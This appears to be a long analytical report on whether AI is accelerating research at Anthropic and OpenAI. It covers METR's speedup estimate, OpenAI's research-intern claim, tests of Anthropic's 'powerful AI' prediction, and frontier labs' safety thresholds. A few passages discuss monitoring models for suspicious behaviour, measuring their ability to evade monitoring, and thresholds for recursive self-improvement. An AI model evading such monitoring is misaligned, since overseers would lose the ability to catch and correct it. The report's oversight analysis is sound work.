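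Ruling out these inputs still leaves several possible causes. AI may have sped up the staff, people may have found an unusually good training method, or Anthropic may have adopted one that its competitors already had. To tell these apart, METR had to rely on interviews and on internal data about particular parts of the work. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause, and Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

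The 80% also applies only to the current acceleration. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the initial speedup in late 2025. Both can be true because a one-time improvement raises the pace only until researchers have used up its benefits. If the pace stays high after that, something else must be sustaining it, and METR thinks this is now mostly AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine the doubling with the 80% attributed to AI to get an AI-driven speedup of 1.7. This estimate led them to bring their forecasts forward. Because speedups multiply, one natural way to get the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The other causes then account for a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15.

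This result provides a check on the surveys and the code counts. Under Redwood Research's formula, an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 requires a labor uplift of about 3.7, which is plausible for October if coding agents alone were providing about 2.5 in the spring. Under the same formula, the informal staff figure of 12 would make overall progress almost three times as fast, a speedup at the very top of METR's range. But under Cotra's model, sustaining a doubled pace requires an uplift of about 10, and Cotra thinks the staff's figure fits surprisingly well. METR's estimate therefore makes uplifts well above 2 much more believable, but it can't show whether the uplift is 4 or 12.

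An experiment would be better evidence of AI's share than any of this because it would test the cause directly. Anthropic could withhold its newest internal models from a random selection of research projects for two months, and people who didn't know which projects had the models could judge the results. The comparison would be imperfect because projects share code and ideas, and the company would lose some progress by running the experiment.

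### Did reasoning models cause the speedup?

AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. AI agents were still too weak to do much research at the time. The speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering.

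In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each of four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted models left out of the fit. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Three measures showed clear acceleration: the Epoch index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described these three best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

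The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. A change would also have been hard to detect, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. Several of the other curves also fitted individual measures well, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but weak evidence on whether it is still speeding up.

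nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread of comments, used this history to challenge METR's interpretation soon after the assessment came out. The 2024 acceleration was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once and was fairly steady before and after. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of what reasoning models did, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did at first, and it isn't. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

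This is the best of the rival explanations, and figures that Anthropic published in December show that reinforcement learning alone can have effects this large. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss is better. Some of the figures appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary:

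| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, which is about a year of progress at Anthropic's old rate. The two models had the same loss, so nearly all of the gain must have come after pretraining. GPT-4.5 was a much better predictor of text than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss as one another, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

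Total training compute might not reveal such a change, because a company could spend a growing share of its compute on reinforcement learning while the total grew as steadily as before. So nostalgebraist's explanation could still be right even though METR is confident that faster compute growth wasn't responsible. However, METR did see separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and it still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. METR also thinks other factors contributed in late 2025, and these could include a late gain from reinforcement learning.

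Results from 2027 could help distinguish the two explanations. If reinforcement learning gave Anthropic a one-time increase in pace, AECI should keep rising at about 29 points a year, or more slowly as the gains run out. If AI is responsible, better models should speed up research further, and AECI should rise faster unless compute or other bottlenecks prevent it. A steady pace would be only modest evidence against AI's role, because AI might be speeding up research too little for the gains to compound. Another doubling of the pace would be difficult to explain without AI's contribution.

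### A bigger model, tuned scores and a short baseline

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from Mythos Preview, which belongs to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's Opus line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that if this model used more compute than the usual trend, later models could return to a slower pace. Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, gives this some support, since it scored only about one point above the earlier trend, compared with almost six for Mythos Preview. The size of the acceleration also depends heavily on when the analyst assumes the trend changed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives ratios of 1.86 and 4.28 for two choices of date.

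METR's later data include several unreleased models, which make a one-time jump a less likely explanation. Mowshowitz reports that the estimated acceleration with those models is about 1.9, up from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and concluded that a jump alone doesn't fit, but that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well. On that reading, the acceleration is real but a good deal smaller than 1.9.

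Kaplan's article gives another reason to doubt that compute explains the trend. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains. Both claims come from the company, but they agree with METR's conclusion from the internal data.

Benchmark tuning could affect AECI in either direction. Anthropic builds the index from tests it runs itself, and it might work harder to improve on those tests than on others. The change in late 2025 also appears in the public Epoch index, as nostalgebraist notes, so quirks of Anthropic's tests can't fully explain it. But both indexes favor tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to train on. If AI helps researchers mainly by producing more training problems of this kind, scores could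 rise twice as fast while messier abilities improve at nearly the old rate. For this reason, METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks and called the link to wider abilities uncertain. It also warned that models are approaching the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

The baseline is only nineteen months long and includes few major models, so a slow stretch in the middle could make normal progress afterward look like a doubling. METR listed an unusually slow earlier rate as one way it might be wrong. nostalgebraist's comparison suggests this is a real possibility, because Anthropic was not yet improving at OpenAI's new pace during most of the period. A comparison with OpenAI's growth after OpenAI accelerated would give a ratio well below 2, but it would show whether Anthropic is now faster than OpenAI was, not whether Anthropic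 sped up.

These explanations overlap, so adding up their effects would count some of them twice. For example, a delayed gain from reinforcement learning would also make the baseline look slow. Anthropic's progress probably accelerated, since nearly all of METR's estimates are well above 1 and the public index also shows the change. A doubling is a reasonable central estimate. There is much less public evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration.

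### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and it removed most of what METR found most informative. METR could still name the kinds of evidence removed, which included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The concern is plausible because a detailed account of which methods were working best would be very valuable to a competitor.

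The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. Outsiders can redraw the AECI graph, dispute its baseline and fit other lines to it, and within days they had done so. They cannot test the 80% figure in a similar way, so readers have to treat it as the opinion of informed but uncertain people. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. Publishing everything would have made the argument easier to check but might not have settled it.

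METR was mostly, but not fully, independent of Anthropic. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI use for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

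In one case, outsiders can compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI speeds up its research. Its August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2, a threshold that matters for Anthropic's safety policy.

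### Measures that companies could share

Kaplan's article is a response to OpenAI's proposal to base limits on AI development partly on pretraining loss. Loss is useful because researchers can use it to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, and because a company can track it for years without running out of difficult questions, as happens with benchmarks. Each company calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can't compare the numbers, but they can compare how quickly each company's loss falls.

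Loss has the opposite fault to AECI as a measure of acceleration, because it misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. A company could therefore double its rate of improvement without visibly changing its loss curve. oaoage summarizes two other problems that Anthropic raises. The first is that a company can shift its loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. The second is that if developers agreed to a limit on loss, they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

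Anthropic prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and others. It has also said it will bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. More evaluators would reduce the dependence on METR's judgment, especially if they wrote down their estimates of AI's share before seeing each other's. The public would still need Anthropic to redact less, or to release the evidence once it was too old to help a competitor.

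## Checking dated goals and predictions: OpenAI's research intern and Anthropic's "powerful AI"

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached the first of its two dated goals, an automated research intern. Alongside the claim, it published charts of how its researchers use AI agents, so outsiders can examine the claim more closely than most company announcements. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 came with no such data, and its deadline hasn't passed. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked out what should already have happened if the prediction is right.

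### Which came first, the definition or the result?

OpenAI defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven reported the "few days" in March 2026, and in April Pachocki described an intern as something that carries out a particular idea for improving a model. Both main parts of the definition were public about five months before the announcement, so OpenAI, which graded itself, mostly didn't write the definition after seeing what its system could do.

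Neither was public when OpenAI set the goal. In October 2025, Altman spoke only of an "intern-level AI research assistant", according to Engadget, and Pachocki of speeding up OpenAI's researchers. The company could therefore choose between two descriptions in September, and it had not set a threshold for meeting either one.

OpenAI didn't name a model or product as the intern, either. Its measurements cover most of the coding agents its research staff use, and those tools kept changing. The deadline is less of a problem, because the data come from August or earlier, which is in time even if "by September" means before the month began.

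### What the September figures measure

Some of OpenAI's figures measure how much researchers use agents, some measure what the researchers produce, and some measure what the agents can do. Only the last group is directly relevant to the definition.

| Figure | What it measures | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Use | Researchers give agents a lot of work, of unknown length and quality |
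| More than $600 of AI a day for the median researcher, $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Use | Agents are part of ordinary work, not only of a few enthusiasts' work |
| Record number of experiments per active experimenter | Output | The October 2025 aim of speeding up researchers |
| Agents' work by research phase, with little high-level planning | Use | "Well-defined" tasks "under human direction" |
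| Rising success rates at several task lengths | Ability | "Can carry out" research tasks |
| Human help in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks | Ability, and its limits | "Under human direction", but not working alone |

The usage figures are the weakest evidence, though they attracted the most attention. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent makes any progress. Kahn nonetheless reported the 3.1 as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked. The dollar figures have the same weakness, and they value the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which may be well above its own costs. Both sets of figures do show how fast researchers' use of agents grew. In January the median researcher used agents only modestly, and before June all the agents together ran for fewer hours than people worked.

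The number of experiments measures only intermediate output, since an experiment can be pointless. OpenAI also acknowledges that its computing power had grown significantly since 2025, and researchers with more chips would probably run more experiments even without agents.

A drop in researchers' requests for help from colleagues is better evidence that the agents are useful, though it drew less notice. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where requests rose to match. Troubleshooting is work an intern might do, and researchers seem to have asked colleagues less often because the agents were good enough. However, most of these requests were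 probably for much less than three days' work.

### How often the agents succeed

Success rates come closest to testing the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at each task length.

OpenAI's follow-up report of November 18 gave the rates at which agents finished tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting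 better at choosing what to delegate.

All these tasks are shorter than the longest ones in the definition. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a success rate for tasks of several days, so outsiders have to extrapolate. In October, the odds of success were 0.85 on tasks of about three hours (46% success against 54% failure) and 0.54 on tasks of about six hours. Doubling the length therefore cut the odds by 37%. If two more doublings had the same effect, agents would complete on their own about 18% of tasks that take 24 working hours, or three working days.

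The rate was probably lower in early September, because it was still rising. Allowing human help, as the definition does, would raise it. If more than half of successes involve help, as they did for four-to-eight-hour tasks in the first half of the year, counting the assisted ones at least doubles the rate. OpenAI could replace this guesswork by publishing the share of three-day tasks its agents complete, and it is odd that the company announced it had met a goal about such tasks without giving that figure.

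### Critics and defenders

Gear Live, which objected that OpenAI had set and graded its own test, also argues that the definition is easy to meet because it covers only well-defined tasks that a person steers and that take days, not months. That description is fair, but these limits also distinguish an intern from the automated researcher OpenAI plans for 2028.

The venture capitalist Tunguz compares OpenAI's agents to a second and third shift that a company has begun to pay for, and asks when those shifts will produce more than the first. Tunguz puts a top researcher's AI bill at $2.5 million a year, or about $7,000 a day with no days off. The same post says engineers face a "50% scrap rate" from agents that ran all night. If that rate comes from OpenAI's figure on human help, it is too harsh, because those tasks succeeded, but the question about what the extra shifts produce is still a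 good one. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned against the natural reading of the 3.1 figure, that each researcher had gained the equivalent of three colleagues.

A survey in OpenAI's November report gives a rough idea of the real gain from agents. The median respondent, out of 101, would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that is the most they would give up, six people with the agents are worth about as much as ten without them, so each person with agents is worth about 1.7 without. The question was hypothetical, and some respondents may have compared frontier agents with older ones instead of with none, which would lower the estimate. By October, agents were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. Even allowing for the survey's limits, a researcher plus 5.7 agents seems to be worth much less than 6.7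 researchers.

Spending grew even faster. The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 in October, about four times the August figure, and Udinmwen reported bills of up to $23,000 a day for top researchers. Increases like these are poor evidence that OpenAI has built a research intern specifically. The software developer Willison (2026) remarked that agents took off at OpenAI in 2026 "like pretty much everyone else", and most of those other teams have not announced an intern.

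The harshest independent test was of open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave AI agents the questions that two unpublished AI papers had answered, as written down by the papers' own authors. The agents had thousands of dollars in credits to do the research, but they fell short. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, which claimed success only on well-defined tasks, but it is some reason to doubt that the 2028 goal will be met.

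OpenAI's defenders could reply that human interns also need direction, and that few companies would expect them to complete most three-day research tasks without help. The agents' contributions also seem to have become more valuable since the announcement. Researchers interviewed for the November report still complained of "AI slop" and poor judgment, and they credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which would be strong work for an intern.

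### A verdict on the intern

OpenAI very likely met its goal if the goal is read loosely, to mean that its agents can finish some well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that a few of those tasks would take a skilled person several days. An estimated success rate of 18% without help would still produce many successes across a large research organization, and the best public models complete about half of METR's clean tasks that take people 27 hours.

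A strict reading would require an intern that a researcher could rely on, say one that finishes at least half of the three-day tasks it receives with no human help between the assignment and the final check. OpenAI has not shown that its agents can do this, and its own data suggest that they could not in September. In October, agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, and longer tasks are unlikely to be easier.

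On a third reading, based on the October 2025 livestream, the goal is met if the system meaningfully accelerates OpenAI's researchers. It probably does. Researchers run more experiments, need less technical support and say they would trade colleagues for agents. But in its September report, OpenAI said only that the data were "consistent with" a broad internal impression of faster research, and warned that the pace of progress would probably not keep up with the individual metrics.

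A grader should record the goal as met, because the loose reading is closest to what OpenAI wrote. But the goal was easy as worded, and "intern" suggests more reliability than the company has demonstrated. A forecaster who had bet in 2025 on the strict reading could reasonably refuse to pay.

### Turning "powerful AI" into a test

Anthropic's prediction is harder to grade because the company worded it several ways. In March 2025, it sent the White House recommendations for an AI action plan. According to Redwood Research, the accompanying blog post said "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 and cited an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay said only that such AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The recommendations said powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that it "will be built during this Administration",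 which ends in January 2029.

"We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean 25%. Greenblatt settled on about 50% and gave the company credit for making a prediction at all. He took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year but said a charitable reader might accept the first half, so the prediction can be judged at the start of July 2027.

Greenblatt then reasoned that an AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners, runs in millions of copies and works alone for weeks should be able to automate virtually all AI research and development, and make progress at least about as fast as people would. It should also be able to take over the remote scientific work at almost any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. There might not be enough chips to do all these jobs at once, but there should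 be enough for perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States.

If AI systems clearly can't do any of this by July 2027, the prediction was wrong. The first ability is the best to check, because the companies' employees will know whether they are still needed. An AI that a laboratory keeps from customers would still count, because Anthropic predicted only that powerful AI would exist.

### Working backward from March 2027

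Waiting until July 2027 to check the prediction would be unsatisfactory, especially if it is right, because governments would have lost their time to prepare by then. Anthropic had published hardly any intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt constructed some. He assumed that progress would be fairly smooth and that powerful AI would finish training in March 2027.

Greenblatt based the intermediate stages on the scenario in AI 2027. Powerful AI falls somewhere between two of that scenario's milestones, at a point the scenario reaches in September 2027. He judged that the real world in October 2025 had got only as far as the scenario's June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from there to powerful AI, but only 17 months remained until March 2027, so he shortened each stage to about 60% of its original length. The table shows the resulting stages for 2026. In the table, speed means how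 many times faster research engineers work with AI, counting meetings and design as well as coding.

| Date | Speed of engineers | Tasks AI can do at the company | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most day-long engineering tasks | Speed roughly reached, tasks probably not |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most two-week tasks | Speed perhaps reached, tasks missed |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks of many months, and 90% of tasks of a few weeks | Speed perhaps exceeded, tasks missed by far |
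| December 2026 | Engineers hardly needed | Virtually all research engineering | Missed |

In February 2027, AI would take over virtually all AI research and development, and powerful AI would follow a month later.

Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance, mainly because it required progress far above the trend. Extending METR's time-horizon trend to the end of 2026 gave 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80%, on tasks cleaner than a company's own. He also expected the last few skills needed to automate engineering to take longer than the trend implied, and thought one to four years might separate automated engineering from powerful AI. An algorithmic breakthrough could shorten these timelines, but by his count, breakthroughs large enough to break the trend come about once a decade.

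Greenblatt had some sympathy for one counterargument. AI could barely do software engineering on its own in early 2024 but was fairly good at it by late 2025, so someone who distrusted trend lines might reasonably think that another year and a half of similar progress would produce "powerful AI".

### The score in December 2026

AI is far behind the schedule for completing tasks. By September, it was supposed to complete most engineering tasks that take people many months. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's time horizon to estimate performance on a company's internal tasks. Kinniment and colleagues measured a horizon of up to 27 hours in November, which gives 13.5 hours for public models. If the best internal models have twice the horizon, the estimate is 27 hours, or between three and four working days, which is still short of the two-week milestone due in June.

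OpenAI's data are less favorable. Its agents completed fewer than half of even the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, which puts their 50% horizon at a little over two hours. The two companies' tasks may differ, and researchers don't give agents a random sample of their work, but both figures are far short of "many months".

On speed, the schedule looks surprisingly good. Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times as fast would make AI progress only about 70% faster. The AI Futures Project later inferred from METR's October assessment of Anthropic that AI had sped up progress there by about 70%. Combined with Greenblatt's estimate, this suggests that Anthropic's engineers were working ten times as fast, double what the schedule required in September. In late 2025 Greenblatt had put only a 15% chance on a speedup above tenfold by the end of 2026, with a central forecast of 1.75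 times.

The calculation is uncertain because it combines a rough rule with an estimate whose main evidence Anthropic redacted. But the result is close to the uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff informally reported and the 10 that Cotra estimated. Even if the true figure for engineers were 3 or 4, it would still be well above Greenblatt's forecast.

In his schedule, Greenblatt expected speed and independence to increase together, as most people would have in 2025, but speed seems to have increased without a matching increase in independence. The most likely explanation is that researchers make up for what the agents lack by breaking projects into pieces, running several agents at once, throwing away failures and stepping in when an agent gets stuck. This can make a team very fast even if no agent can run a month-long project on its own.

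The main test of Anthropic's prediction is how independently AI works, because powerful AI has to do the work without people. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while people supervised, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The increase is remarkable, but for the prediction to come true, AI would have to do nearly all of the work, with almost no supervision, by next summer. Even if the trend continues, as in Benjamin Todd's projection, Claude would be close to automating all of the research only at the end of 2027.

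Amodei's essay said powerful AI could prove unsolved mathematical theorems, and that part of the description has already come true. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, but AI systems clearly can prove theorems that nobody had proved before. They evidently became able to do research-level mathematics before they could maintain a messy codebase for a month.

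### How likely is it now?

Greenblatt said in advance that he would raise his estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15% if, by June 2026, engineers were three times as fast and AI usually completed multiweek tasks. Only the first may have happened. By his reasoning, the chance should have been below 15% in the summer, and less time remains now.

The best argument for a higher number is that research has sped up. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year of November 2026. Greenblatt had expected large speedups only at a higher level of capability, so the speedup is some evidence for Anthropic's view. METR's time horizons also exceeded the trend he relied on, at 27 hours rather than 16, although METR changed its tasks in between. A reader's comment on his post that Anthropic's model "seems to be on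 track" had some basis.

Even with compounding, AI would have to go from often failing three-day tasks to completing whole research programs in about seven months. A probability near Greenblatt's original 6%, or slightly above it, still seems reasonable.

If July comes without powerful AI, that will be modest evidence about who had the better model of AI progress. With Anthropic at 50% and Greenblatt at 6%, a miss is 94/50, or 1.9, times as likely on Greenblatt's view as on Anthropic's. A hit would be much stronger evidence, because it is more than eight times as likely on Anthropic's view. The size of the miss matters too. If AI runs most of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, the company will have been some months off on the date but right about a development that most people dismissed.

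Anthropic doesn't appear to have repeated or withdrawn the date in 2026. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like the prediction. The closest thing to a restatement since then is a joint statement signed by Anthropic's chief executive, among others. The statement, which Clark quotes in full, says that leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and calls for the option to buy time. Anthropic also told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Both statements suggest that the company still expects major progress soon, but neither includes a date to check. Greenblatt asked Anthropic to admit the error if the prediction fails and to publish new predictions. A new prediction would be more credible if the company published it before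 July.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025, Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that it might be "writing essentially all of the code" in twelve. He didn't specify whose code he meant. Both deadlines have passed, the first in September 2025 at the latest and the second in March 2026.

If he meant all the code in the world, the first prediction was wrong. Even at Anthropic, where staff had the newest models and every reason to use them, Greenblatt's best guess in late 2025 was that AI wrote a majority of the committed code (code added to the permanent codebase). Ordinary companies were very unlikely to be ahead of Anthropic. If the prediction covered only Anthropic's code, it was probably still wrong, but by less. Claude's share of new code there had passed 80% by May 2026, so it may have reached 90% within about a year of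 the deadline.

The prediction has certainly come true for some teams. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a team that built a product with no manually written code. But people can support either verdict by choosing which example to cite, since a bank would serve as a counterexample.

The result also depends on which code is counted. Suppose engineers at a company commit 100,000 lines in a month, 70% of them written by AI, and also generate 400,000 lines of throwaway scripts, 95% of them written by AI. AI has then written 90% of all 500,000 lines, although people still wrote 30% of the committed code. Greenblatt noted that AI's share was higher for single-use scripts, so Anthropic could have reached 90% much earlier on a count that included them than on one limited to committed code.

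He also doubted the share was worth predicting. In autumn 2025, when AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code, employees reported that it made them only 20% to 40% more productive. At OpenAI, the team that wrote no code found progress slower than expected at first, because the agent lacked the tools and structure it needed. The engineers spent their time providing them and breaking large goals into smaller pieces for the agent to build.

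## Checking safety thresholds and the promises attached to them

A company usually wants to announce that it has reached a goal. It has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed a safety threshold, because crossing one commits it to something slow or expensive, such as tighter security or a delayed model. The same evidence can count toward both a goal and a threshold. OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement describes a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That is close to the research intern the company announced in September 2026. A grader should check whether companies are declaring goals too early or thresholds too late.

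### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with thresholds for AI research. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Threshold | When a company meets it | What the company must then do |
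|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI could replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles and AI is plausibly a major cause | Improve security, monitoring and testing, and get outside review of any heavily redacted risk report |
| OpenAI, High | AI is worth a mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher, compared with 2024 | Meet its High security standard |
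| OpenAI, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards for this level |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Protect the model better against theft, and review a safety case before wide use |
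| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at similar cost | The same, with security that would stop most state hackers |

The thresholds differ, so a company progressing twice as fast as before might have crossed Anthropic's but would be far from OpenAI's Critical level. The word "substantially" in Google DeepMind's threshold is vague, though in February 2025 the company gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example.

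OpenAI has since changed how it applies its framework. In August, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. By November, it required safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists what the company plans to do if it meets its threshold, though it would not have to stop. It would fund unusually ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people or models, and systematically test its models' alignment. The company separately recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which a developer would have to show that even its chief executive could not misuse its models to cause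 a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies in the more likely case, where several companies are close together and some are careless, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even then.

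### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold was for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was for AI that could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. The July 2026 policy has no entry-level threshold. It suggests that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible, even though Anthropic used to have one.

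The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The company had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive told TIME that making such commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

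Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post defending the rewrite, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions stated that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was binding.

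It seems fairest to record the old pledge as withdrawn rather than broken, because there is little sign that Anthropic had reached the point where it would have had to pause. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low at the time. Dropping the pledge after that point would have broken it. Still, a pledge that the company can cancel when it becomes inconvenient deserves much less credit than Anthropic often got for this one.

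Two later revisions changed the threshold itself. Anthropic described the April 2026 revision as mostly clarification, with "some substantive changes" to match its original intent. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that a large contribution from AI would not meet the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, because that trend gives no particular reason to expect runaway progress. For example, suppose models used to gain 15 points a year on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Easy discoveries run out, and the gain would now be only 7 points without AI, but AI keeps it at 14. The threshold would not be met, because models are improving slightly more slowly than before, even though AI has doubled the pace they would otherwise have had.

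That is a reasonable choice for a threshold meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement. But such a company would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and the threshold would not detect that. The timing was also awkward because the new wording took effect on July 8, a week before the date for which Anthropic assessed its models in its next risk report. The change probably made little difference in this case, since METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up.

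### From "very low" risk to "may imminently meet"

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In the first, from February 2026, it argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this part of the report and concluded that it did not adequately support Anthropic's claim. Besides other weaknesses in the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

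METR wrote that, from the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field. A grader should record both findings, because a company can be right about its risk without having shown it, and may be wrong the next time it relies on an equally weak argument.

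Anthropic published its August *Risk Report* (2026) on the 14th, covering models as of July 15, exactly the 30-day gap that the policy allows. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review of the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. When models pass nearly all the tests, a company can no longer use the results to show that the models are far from a threshold and has to rely on estimates of speed instead.

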